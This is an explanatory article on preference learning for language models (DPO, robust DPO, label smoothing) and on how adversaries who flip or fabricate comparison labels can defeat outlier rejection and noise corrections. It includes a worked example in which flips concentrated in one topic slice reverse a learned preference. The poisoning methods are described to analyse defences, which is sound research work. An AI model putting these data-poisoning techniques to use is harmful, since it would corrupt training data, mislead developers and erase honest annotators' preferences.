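# Can adversaries exploit outlier rejection in preference learning to discard honest feedback?

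## How models learn from comparisons, and why some comparisons are thrown out

Preference learning is a late stage in training a language model. Once the model can write fluent text, its developers collect judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Some of those judgements always look wrong. Statisticians have long handled such data by outlier rejection, which means dropping or discounting the points that fit worst with the rest, and many recent methods for training language models do the same to human feedback. This protects the model from careless labelling, but someone who controls part of the data might learn to influence whose feedback the training procedure ignores.

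### From a choice to a probability

Preference learning uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, while the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the recipient.

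Annotators usually see the two responses side by side. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the rating scale varies. A five-point scale allows a tie, but the eight-point scale in some of Anthropic's early work made annotators lean one way. Developers then commonly reduce the answer to a binary label. Much of the labelling goes through outside vendors, who deliver it in weekly batches. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, so some data is rejected before it reaches any algorithm.

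To learn from binary labels, developers need a theory of how people produce them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a hidden reward r, a single number for how good the response is, and assumes that only the difference in reward matters:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The difference is the log-odds of choosing A, so a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Some dissent is normal under this model, since 27% of sincere choices will still go to B when the difference is 1.

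### Two routes to a tuned model

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that assigns a number to any response, to make the observed labels as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. They then tune the language model to produce responses with high reward. A penalty with strength β keeps the tuned model from drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing odd responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

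Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The penalized problem has a known solution: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by exp(r/β), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Read backwards, this means that any tuned model already implies a reward for each response:

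r̂(y) = β · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability. The constant cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. For a comparison with preferred response w and rejected response l, the margin is

m = r̂(w) − r̂(l)

and it measures, in log-odds, how strongly the current model agrees with the label. A negative margin means that the model disagrees. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the average over all comparisons of

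loss = −log σ(m)

which is the same loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, with the implied reward in place of a separate one. Developers still rely on it. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a DPO stage with over 200,000 pairs, for which another language model acted as the judge. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 pairs, some of them annotated by hand, with β set to 0.1.

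The gradient of the loss, which determines how each comparison moves the model, is where the trouble with bad labels starts:

gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l) ]

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which makes w more likely and l less likely. The factor σ(−m) is the comparison's weight, and it grows as the margin m falls.

To use invented numbers for the necklace question, suppose training has so far raised the long answer's log-probability by 12 relative to the reference model and lowered the short answer's by 8. With β = 0.1, the implied rewards differ by 0.1 × 20 = 2 in favour of the long answer. If an annotator chose the long answer, the comparison has a margin of +2 and a weight of σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. If the annotator chose the short answer, the margin is −2 and the weight is about 0.88, so the label has about seven times as much influence on the model's update.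 At a margin of −4, the weight would be about 0.98, close to its upper limit of 1.

This weighting is sensible for clean data, since the model has most to learn where it is wrong. The weight can't simply be removed either, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it can make the model's output degenerate. But the formula doesn't account for why the model and the label disagree, so an accidental click, a sincere preference for short answers and a deliberate lie all get the same weight of 0.88.

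### Why developers distrust some labels

Some comparisons are thrown out because annotators make mistakes. They may misread a response or miss a factual error in it. Annotators may also be required to choose between two equally good responses, in which case the label records a preference they didn't have.

Honest disagreement seems to be a bigger source of conflicting labels than either. A comparison is honest here if its label reports what the annotator preferred, even if most other people would have chosen differently. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA. They did not count pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference as conflicts. When they examined samples by hand, over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear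 prompt. In the MultiPref sample, 38% involved verbosity, compared with 14% that involved errors in the responses.

Better-qualified annotators still disagree. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts label every item, and Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 items where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These are the easier items, so 9.2% is a lower bound on how often the groups conflict. A rule that treated the crowd's choice as the truth would count the experts' labels in these conflicts as errors.

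Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, and gave different answers when asked again. They argue that some annotation is like this, especially on questions of value, and that developers should check for it. In their own test, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, though the filtered verdicts may be the better ones.

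Ghafouri and colleagues describe filtering or down-weighting contested items as part of current practice, and Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement.

The last reason to distrust a comparison is that someone may have corrupted it deliberately. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) contrast random annotation errors with attacks in which someone chooses which labels to swap to steer training toward a particular model. Such an attacker can use pairs already in the dataset without adding many new ones. Researchers formalize the threat in several contamination models, which differ in how much of the data the attacker can corrupt and what the attacker sees beforehand.

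### What a label can reveal about its own cause

If half of the labels on the necklace question favour the long answer, every annotator may be wavering and might choose differently tomorrow. The annotators may instead be divided, with half firmly preferring detail and half brevity. Or they may all consider the answers equal and have picked one because the form required it.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced-choice labels cannot distinguish these cases, however many labels there are, because they determine only the overall balance of preference. Any test that uses these labels to tell two of the cases apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The distinction matters because a developer would want to average out the wavering, preserve the split, and let people abstain on the tie.

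Having annotators label the same pair twice can help a developer tell wavering from a firm split. The developer compares how often two different people disagree with how often one person disagrees with themselves. If annotators are wavering, both rates are 50%. With a firm split, different people still disagree half the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. Letting annotators abstain also shows which pairs are ties. The model that Saravanan and colleagues analyse does not include malicious annotators. Repeated questions would do little against them, since an attacker can give the same false answer twice and look exactly like a person with a firm minority preference.

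Often there is only one label per comparison. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper that introduces a down-weighting method called RW-DPO, work out how well anyone could spot a label flip (a swap of the preferred and the rejected response) in that situation. They make the problem as easy as they can. The tester knows d, the true log-odds with which annotators prefer one response to the other, and has to decide whether a label is as the annotator gave it or flipped, with equal odds beforehand. The best strategy is to call the label flipped whenever it goes against the sign of d. Its probability of error is

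1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

For d = 1 this is 1/(1 + 2.72), or about 0.27. For d = 3 it is 1/(1 + 20.1), or about 0.05.

The formula is the Bradley–Terry probability that an honest annotator chooses the less popular response. The test marks such a choice as flipped, but it accepts a label that an attacker has flipped from the less popular response to the more popular one. No better test can avoid either error, because the label is the only evidence available.

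Equal odds mean that half the labels are flipped, which is a lot. If only one in ten is flipped, any rule that rejects every label on the unpopular side does worse. By Bayes' rule, about 77% of the comparisons it rejects would be honest at d = 1, and still 31% at d = 3.

Finding every flip in a dataset is even harder. Luo and colleagues prove that this requires margins on the order of log n, where n is the number of comparisons. For 200,000 comparisons, that means odds of very roughly 200,000 to 1 on every pair, and experts who disagree with each other half the time fall far short of that. Their proof also assumes that the tester knows the true d, which no developer does. A real rule has to judge each comparison against a model that was fitted partly to the suspect comparisons.

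### What an attacker may want from a rejection rule

Computer security researchers have terms for this from their work on spam filters. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes integrity attacks, which get hostile input accepted, from availability attacks, which get harmless input blocked. In its "rogue filter" example of an availability attack, the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking normal mail. The paper also mentions a merchant who wants a security system to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders.

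In an integrity attack on preference data, the attacker tries to get corrupted comparisons past the filter. Such attacks have a long record outside language models. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports attacks on spam and sentiment classifiers whose defenders filtered anomalies out of the training data. By adding 3% poisoned data, the attackers raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. One method was to place the poisoned points in tight clusters, so that a filter looking for isolated points would keep them.

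In the availability attack, the attacker submits labels that make other people's honest comparisons look like outliers, so that those comparisons are removed. The attacker's labels don't need to directly affect what the model learns.

Preference learning can also let an attacker get honest comparisons reversed, which is impossible with a filter that only passes or blocks messages. Some training rules train on the opposite of a suspect label instead of ignoring it. In RW-DPO, for example, a comparison whose reliability weight falls below one half pushes the model the other way. Reversal changes the majority with fewer labels than removal does. Suppose there are 60 honest labels for one kind of answer and 40 against, each with equal pull. An attacker would have to get 21 of the 60 removed to change the majority, but only 11 reversed, because each reversal takes a label from one side and adds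 it to the other.

To turn outlier rejection against honest feedback, an adversary would have to make it remove or reverse honest comparisons. Whether corrupted comparisons survive also matters, because the adversary's labels can hardly shift the fitted model, and so make honest labels look wrong, if the rule throws them out first.

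## Guarantees against random label flips

The random-flip model is the mildest model of corruption because nobody chooses which labels go wrong. Every label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the prompt, the responses and the other labels, and the developer knows ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, used this model to derive a DPO variant called robust DPO (rDPO) and bound its error. rDPO adjusts the loss so that the effect of flipped labels cancels on average, without trying to find them or rejecting any labels. An attacker therefore has no rejection rule to turn against honest annotators, and can only try to prevent this cancellation.

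### What random flips do to the data

The annotator first makes an honest choice, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the label then flips with probability ε. Suppose a share q of honest annotators prefer response A. Labels for A come from choices of A that didn't flip and choices of B that did, so their expected share is

p = (1−ε)·q + ε·(1−q) = ε + (1−2ε)·q

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.86. Random flips pull every majority toward 50%, but never past it as long as ε is below one half. Anyone who knows ε can undo the distortion:

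q = (p−ε) / (1−2ε)

For p = 0.86, the correction gives 0.81/0.90 = 0.90. It also recovers the 10% who sincerely preferred B, because the model counts their dissent as honest preference rather than noise.

Developers can rarely apply this formula directly because many prompts have only one label. They instead have to build the correction into the loss and apply it to each comparison separately.

### Deriving the corrected loss

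The DPO loss at margin m is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Flipping a label changes the sign of the margin, so if the honest label has margin m and is flipped with probability ε, the expected loss is (1−ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m) instead of the correct ℓ(m).

The remedy is a replacement loss L whose expected value, after the random flip, equals the clean loss. This has to hold whichever way the honest choice went, which gives two equations:

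(1−ε)·L(m) + ε·L(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1−ε)·L(−m) + ε·L(m) = ℓ(−m)

To get rid of L(−m), multiply the equation for ℓ(m) by 1−ε and the equation for ℓ(−m) by ε, then subtract. The left side becomes [(1−ε)² − ε²]·L(m), and the bracket equals 1−2ε. So

L(m) = [ (1−ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m) ] / (1−2ε)

This is the rDPO loss. It is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss, meaning that its expectation equals the clean loss for every comparison and at every stage of training.

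The formula has a simpler form. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, it reduces to

L(m) = ℓ(m) − [ε/(1−2ε)]·m

rDPO is ordinary DPO plus a fixed bonus for agreeing with the label. Random flips make annotators look less decided than they were, and the bonus compensates by slightly exaggerating every label. As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, this also exaggerates the flipped labels, but they are a minority, so the net effect is to correct in the right direction.

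In the necklace example, the model favoured the long answer by a margin of 2. Suppose the honest label also favours the long answer, and the flip probability ε is 0.1. The clean loss is ℓ(2) = 0.127. The rDPO loss is −0.123 if the label is not flipped and 2.377 if it is, so its average is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, the same as the clean loss. Plain DPO would average 0.327.

### Label smoothing works in the opposite direction

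An older remedy is conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed in a 2023 note. It applies label smoothing, a standard trick against overconfident classifiers, by training on a blend of the label and its opposite:

(1−ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + ε·m

Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO rewards agreement with the label by adding ε/(1−2ε) to DPO's gradient weight, σ(−m), while cDPO penalizes agreement by subtracting ε. The table applies both formulas to the necklace question, with a model margin of 2 for the long answer, an honest label for the same answer and a flip rate of 10%. On clean labels, DPO's gradient weight toward the long answer would be 0.12.

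| Loss | Weight if the label survives | Weight if the label flips | Average push toward the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| rDPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

At this margin, plain DPO has almost stopped learning because each flipped label, though rare, produces a much larger gradient than each correct one. cDPO shrinks the margin, moving the model back toward no preference between the two responses. Only rDPO's updates are, on average, as large as they would be with clean labels.

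The losses likewise differ in the shares they lead a model to predict. If the model can fit a group of similar comparisons freely, minimizing the rDPO loss takes its predicted share to (p−ε)/(1−2ε), which is the correction from above. Minimizing the cDPO loss takes it to ε + (1−2ε)·p, which applies the distortion a second time. With ε = 0.05, flips reduce an honest share of 0.90 to 0.86, and cDPO reduces it further to about 0.82. So cDPO may be a reasonable guard against overconfidence, but it does not recover what annotators preferred.

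### The price of the correction

An unbiased loss can still be very noisy. In the necklace example, the loss from a single comparison is either −0.12 or 2.38, while the clean value it estimates is 0.13. The estimate is useful only when averaged over many comparisons.

The factor 1/(1−2ε) measures how much random flips amplify sampling noise. Out of 100 labels, 100ε are flipped and cancel as many correct ones, which leaves a net signal of 100(1−2ε). Dividing by 1−2ε restores the full signal but also amplifies the noise.

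Chowdhury and colleagues turn this into a bound for models whose log-probabilities are linear in d adjustable parameters, roughly a language model with everything frozen except its last layer. If the n comparisons cover all the relevant features, then with high probability the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones is at most a constant times

1/(1−2ε) · √(d/n)

The constant depends on β and on how large the margins can get. The same factor also applies to the reward the model loses by being imperfect. Because the error shrinks only as 1/√n, matching the accuracy of clean data takes about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.2 times at a flip rate of 5%, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the bound becomes infinite.

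The result is weaker for a full neural network because the bound contains an extra term that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that more comparisons will eventually bring the model to the right answer.

### How rDPO has fared in experiments

In the original 2024 tests, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the experimenters then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, reviews from the rDPO model had an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as for DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. Applying the same correction when fitting a reward model for RLHF raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

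They also used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, where nobody knows the true flip rate. They tried four values of ε and kept the best, 0.1. With Llama-2-7b, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

rDPO has performed less well in later comparisons. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, repeated the film-review task with somewhat different training settings. Their own method, Hölder-DPO, scored 0.94 at 40% flips and beat every baseline, including rDPO, so rDPO's near-perfect result did not recur. On multilingual dialogues with 40% flips, rDPO did no better than plain DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 57.4% for rDPO, 58.0% for DPO and 63.1% for Hölder-DPO. With a 12-billion-parameter model, they were 59.9%,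 60.2% and 64.7%, respectively.

In the clearest recent test, Luo and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels. A score of 50 means equal quality.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
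| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |

After two passes through the data, rDPO recovered part of the lost performance, while cDPO made it worse. After a single pass, rDPO and DPO were almost the same, averaging 30.4 and 30.0. Two methods that weight each comparison separately averaged about 54 after two passes, even though they weren't given the flip rate.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also includes a baseline named rDPO, whose win rate falls to 27% in one test with 30% of labels flipped. But the paper cites work on response length as the source for rDPO and gives no flip-rate setting, so this may be a different method with the same name.

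The theory seems right about the direction of the effect but too optimistic about its size. This may be because the networks in these experiments are very different from the linear models in the proof, and because developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum.

### What a wrong flip rate does

Outside experiments, the developer doesn't know ε. They can't infer it from the labels for one question, because an observed share of 0.86 fits an honest share of 0.90 with 5% flips as well as it fits an honest share of 0.86 with no flips. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best predictions of held-out labels.

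If the assumed rate is too low, some of the distortion remains. At an assumed rate of zero, rDPO is the same as DPO, and the share stays at 0.86. If the assumed rate is too high, the correction overshoots. When the true rate is 5%, assuming 10% raises the share from 0.86 to 0.95. Assuming 14% raises it to 1.00, where the loss has no minimum because the bonus for agreement keeps lowering it as the margin grows. A real training run ends after a set number of steps, so the margin would be very large rather than infinite.

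Luo and colleagues measured the overshoot in simulations where they knew the true parameters. With no flips, plain DPO had a relative error of 0.16. The version of rDPO they tested, which had to assume a positive flip rate, had an error of 0.45.

Assuming too high a flip rate also harms honest minorities. Suppose nobody has tampered with the data, 90% of annotators prefer A, and the developer assumes 10% flips. The correction gives (0.90−0.10)/0.80 = 1.00, which trains the model as if everyone preferred A. This erases the sincere preference for B, even though rDPO rejects no comparisons. A developer could easily make this mistake by treating the annotators' disagreement rate as the flip rate, since much of that disagreement is honest. An attacker might therefore gain from making a dataset look noisier than it is.

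### An attacker who chooses the labels

The proof assumes that flips are independent of each other and of the content, and that every comparison has the same known flip rate ε. A constructed example shows that an attacker can keep to this rate and still defeat the correction.

An example dataset has 1,400 comparisons, including a slice of 100 about one kind of prompt. Honest annotators prefer A in 90 of those 100. For simplicity, the model fits the slice separately from the rest. Random flips at 5% would leave about 86 labels for A, and the correction would restore A's share to 0.90.

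An attacker with the same 5% budget has 70 flips, and spends all of them on labels for A in the slice. Now 20 labels favour A and 80 favour B. The correction gives

(0.20 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.167

The true value is 0.90. Plain DPO would learn 0.20, cDPO would do slightly better at 0.23, and rDPO would end up further from the true value than either, because it strengthens whichever side leads in the observed labels. This helps honest annotators while they lead, but helps the attacker once the flips reverse the majority. The attacker doesn't need the whole budget, because 41 flips, or 2.9% of the dataset, are enough to change the majority in the slice.

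Here the developer correctly assumes that 5% of the labels are flipped. Knowing this rate doesn't help, because it describes the whole dataset and the damage is concentrated in part of it.

The assumption of an equal flip rate fails badly here, because the attacker has flipped 70% of the labels in the slice and none elsewhere. rDPO also distorts the other 1,300 comparisons by correcting for flips that never happened, so an honest share of 0.90 among them becomes 0.94. Telling the developer about the 70% wouldn't repair the slice, because the formula would return (0.20−0.70)/(1−1.40) = 1.25, and a share can't exceed 1. The attacker flipped 70 of the 90 labels for A and none of the labels for B, so a valid correction needs a separate rate for each kind of label. Some methods let flip rates vary by comparison, but they need a model of where the flips fall.

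The independence assumption also fails, so averaging no longer provides protection. Random flips at a 5% rate would hit about five of the 100 labels in the slice, give or take two or three. Seventy flips would almost never happen by chance, but a coordinated attacker can choose to flip that many.

Less concentrated flips can also distort what a model learns. In some of their simulations, Luo and colleagues tied the chance of a flip to a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features had a skewed distribution, these flips changed the direction of what DPO learned, meaning how much it rewarded each feature relative to the others. rDPO's correction brought the overall strength of the preferences closer to the truth, cutting the relative error from 0.67 to 0.56, but it didn't fix the direction. The average angle between the learned and the true direction was 0.592 radians for rDPO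 and 0.591 for DPO.

They also describe a worse case, in which flips fall exactly on the pairs where the true direction and some other direction disagree. The labels then follow the other direction, and DPO moves toward it. Someone who wanted to train a particular rival preference into the model would flip the labels on those pairs.

The claim that the loss is unbiased therefore fails, because it is about an average over random flips and the attacker's flips are not random. The error bound depends on that claim, so it fails too. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's budget grows in proportion. With 14,000 comparisons, a slice of 1,000, and 700 flips, the observed share would again be 0.20.

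rDPO still limits the influence of any single label when an adversary chooses the flips. Its loss can grow without bound, but a comparison's weight in the gradient always lies between ε/(1−2ε) and (1−ε)/(1−2ε), where ε is the assumed flip rate. At an ε of 5%, that is between 0.06 and 1.06. An attacker therefore can't overwhelm the other labels with a single flip, and must flip more labels to gain more influence. However, the cap rises with ε, reaching 3 at 40%. It also offers little protection to a small slice of the data, where a few dozen flips are enough for an attack.

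Fujisawa and colleagues prove that this influence is bounded but never shrinks to zero, however low a probability the model gives the label. They consider this a defect because a flipped label never stops affecting the model. In the example, however, it helps the honest annotators. Once the model has settled at 0.167, each of the 20 remaining labels for A has a weight of 0.89, and each of the 80 labels for B has a weight of 0.22. The 20 labels for A are all honest and are outvoted only because there are so few of them. A loss that ignored the labels the model found least probable would discard these first.

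## Guarantees against adversaries who adapt to the data

In the last example, the attacker defeated rDPO by choosing which labels to flip, while staying within the assumed flip rate of 5%. Some guarantees hold even when the attacker can choose the labels, but their strength depends on the model of corruption.

### Five models of corruption, from weakest to strongest

An example dataset has 20 comparisons, four on each of five topics: gifts, cooking, travel, history and coding. Each comparison sets a long answer against a short one. In the population the data is sampled from, all topics are equally common, and 75% of honest annotators prefer the long answer on each. In this sample, the labels split 3–1 for the long answer on gifts, history and coding, 4–0 on travel and 2–2 on cooking. The contamination rate ε is 10%, or two of the 20 comparisons, and the attacker wants the model to give short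 answers about gifts.

Equal random flips, the model behind rDPO, are the weakest form of corruption because no attacker sees or chooses anything. They lower the expected share of gift labels for the long answer from 75% to 70%. Starting from the 3–1 split in the sample, they would give the short answer a majority only about one time in 40.

Massart noise lets the flip probability vary. The attacker looks at a prompt and its two responses and picks any probability between 0 and a fixed bound below one half, and the label then flips at random with that probability. The attacker doesn't see the labels and can't add or delete anything. With a bound of 10%, the worst the attacker can do to gifts is the same drop to 70%. With a bound of 40%, the attacker could push gifts down to 55% and leave the other topics at 75%. rDPO can't correct this because it assumes a single flip rate. Since the bound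 is below one half, no topic's expected majority reverses.

The theory of Massart noise usually assumes that every item has one correct label, which isn't true of preferences. A method designed to recover only the majority's answer treats labels from the 25% of annotators who sincerely prefer short answers as more Massart noise.

Huber contamination lets the attacker write whole comparisons, including the prompt, the responses and the label. As Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, define it, the developer's data come from the mixture

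(1 − ε)·D + ε·E

where D is the honest distribution and E is any distribution the attacker likes. The attacker can only add, and chooses E without seeing the sample. Of 20 comparisons, about 18 are honest and two are fabricated. If both fabricated ones favour short answers about gifts, the topic ends up with 2.7 labels for the long answer and 2.9 for the short one, on average. Massart noise with bound ε is a special case. Each honest label survives with probability at least 1 − ε, so the honest distribution is still there at a weight of 1 − ε, and a suitable E can supply the rest.

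A general oblivious adversary may remove data as well as add it. This attacker replaces D with any distribution within a total variation distance of ε, which means moving at most a share ε of the probability. In clean data, 15% of all comparisons are gift comparisons that favour the long answer, and 5% are gift comparisons that favour the short one. Moving ten percentage points from the first group to the second changes the expected split from 3–1 to 1–3. The attacker can do this just by flipping two thirds of the long-answer labels on gifts. Massart noise rules this out because it caps the flip probability of every comparison, whereas an oblivious adversary is limited only on average.

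The adaptive adversary knows the learning algorithm and sees all 20 comparisons and their labels before replacing up to two of them. More restricted versions can only add comparisons, only delete them, or only flip labels. Here the attacker flips two of the three long-answer labels on gifts, which guarantees a 1–3 split.

| Model | Attacker sees the drawn labels | What may change | Gift labels, long vs short |
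|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | – | nothing | 3.0 vs 1.0 |
| Equal random flips | no attacker | labels, all at the same rate | 2.8 vs 1.2 |
| Massart noise | no | labels, each at a rate of at most ε | 2.8 vs 1.2 |
| Huber contamination | no | additions only | 2.7 vs 2.9 |
| Oblivious adversary | no | additions, deletions, replacements, flips | 1.0 vs 3.0 |
| Adaptive adversary | yes | additions, deletions, replacements, flips | 1 vs 3 |

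The counts are averages over many samples, except in the last row, which describes the sample above.

On gifts, the oblivious and adaptive adversaries do about equally well. The adaptive one gains by targeting topics that happen to be closely split. Cooking is split 2–2 by chance, so one flip gives the short answer a majority there and leaves the attacker with another flip. An oblivious adversary has to pick a topic before knowing which ones are close.

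Some algorithms are extremely sensitive to whether the adversary sees the data. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) give the example of a program that tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can hardly affect how often the program accepts, but one who sees the tosses can decide the outcome every time by changing a few dozen of them.

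### How subsampling removes the advantage of seeing the data

Blanc and colleagues conjectured that a simple procedure would always remove this advantage, and proved it for attackers who only add data. Blanc and Valiant have now proved it for every type of corruption in the list above. The procedure starts with an algorithm that needs n comparisons and copes with an oblivious adversary. It collects a much larger pool of m comparisons, and the adaptive adversary corrupts a share ε of them. It then runs the algorithm on n comparisons drawn from the pool at random, without replacement. For any outcome an attacker might want, the adaptive adversary's best chance of causing it is nearly the same as an oblivious adversary's best chance against the original algorithm.

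In the example, suppose the developer collects 2,000 comparisons instead of 20. Each topic now has about 400, with roughly 300 labels for the long answer, give or take nine. No topic is close to a tie that the attacker could exploit. The attacker alters up to 200 comparisons before the developer draws 20 at random. Cooking may well come out at 2–2 again in that sample, but the attacker can no longer alter any comparisons in response.

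An adaptive attacker can also coordinate changes across the whole pool, and most of the proof deals with that. Blanc and Valiant illustrate this with a pool of fair coin tosses, where the attacker may change half of them. The attacker turns over the coins showing the rarer side, so the pool ends up all heads or all tails, with equal chances. No single oblivious adversary can imitate this, because any two tosses from the pool match, while independent draws from a distribution with half heads match only half the time. But a random choice between two oblivious adversaries, one who makes everything heads and one who makes everything tails, imitates it perfectly.

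To prove the theorem, Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, a random choice among oblivious adversaries can approximate any adaptive attack. They fix the values of a small number of records in the corrupted pool. Given those values, a small random subset of the other records behaves almost like independent draws, as an oblivious adversary's data would. Because a few values reveal little about a large pool, the distribution of these draws stays close to one that an oblivious adversary could produce within its budget. A random choice among adversaries does no better on average than the best of them, so some single oblivious adversary does about as well as the adaptive one.

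The price is the size of the pool. Up to a constant factor, the proof needs

m = n⁴ · (ln k)² / τ⁴

where τ is the tolerated difference between the two adversaries' chances of success, and k is the number of versions into which the attacker may turn any one record. For label flips k is 2. Ignoring the constant, a training run on 20 comparisons with a tolerance of 0.1 would call for a pool of about 770 million. If the attacker can write arbitrary text, k is astronomically large. With 1,000 tokens per comparison and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound grows by a further factor of nearly 300 million.

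So nobody will follow this recipe exactly for a language model, although a smaller pool may well be enough in practice. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable for certain tasks. Blanc and Valiant describe one in which the learner estimates how many distinct items a population contains. If the number is at most M, the learner needs only about √M samples when an oblivious adversary deletes some of the data, but about M when the adversary is adaptive. An adaptive adversary can see the sample and delete the repeated items that the usual estimate relies on.

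Other tasks need much less. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that deciding which of two known distributions produced the data requires comparable sample sizes against either adversary, once the contamination rate is slightly rescaled. Blanc and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, need no subsampling. Fitting a reward model by following the average gradient looks a lot like such an algorithm, so the adaptive adversary's extra power over ordinary preference training may be modest.

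The equivalence fails when k is infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a learning problem over an unbounded domain that can be solved when an oblivious adversary adds data but not when an adaptive one does, no matter how much data the learner has. The problem is contrived, and it doesn't concern label flips, where k is always 2.

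### Why the result doesn't rescue guarantees for random flips

The theorem compares two adversaries who can make the same kinds of changes at the same rate and differ only in what they see. It doesn't weaken the oblivious adversary. Subsampling doesn't remove corruption either, because a pool with 10% corruption yields a subsample with about the same percentage.

Subsampling can therefore help an algorithm only if it already withstands an oblivious adversary, and rDPO doesn't. The attacker who flipped 70 of the 90 labels for A in one slice could have achieved almost the same result without seeing the sample, by arranging in advance to flip 78% of such labels. To concentrate the flips, the attacker only needs to know roughly what the data will be about.

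Blanc and Valiant similarly conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness compared with publishing it. This is bad news for preference data, because keeping the labels secret is one of the few defences that require no extra work from a developer.

### Learning a reward when an attacker has rewritten some comparisons

Defences against an adaptive adversary must be designed to tolerate concentrated corruption. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for RLHF on a fixed dataset when an attacker may rewrite a share ε of the comparisons, including the responses. They call their model Huber contamination, but their attacker inspects the data first, so it is adaptive.

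They assume that honest labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response. The rewards must be bounded, the developer must know ε, and the dataset must contain at least on the order of d/ε² comparisons. The data must also have good coverage, meaning that they contrast responses in enough different ways to reveal the weight of each feature. Under uniform coverage, every direction in feature space has at least a minimum amount of variation, ξ. With one yes-or-no feature for each of the five topics, ξ would be 1/5, because only a fifth of the comparisons provide information about gifts.

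The algorithm is a form of outlier rejection. After a filter has dealt with suspicious features, it fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood:

1. Start with all feature weights at zero.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of the comparisons to which the current weights give the highest probability, and drop the rest.
3. Refit the weights to the comparisons that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit improves by less than ε².

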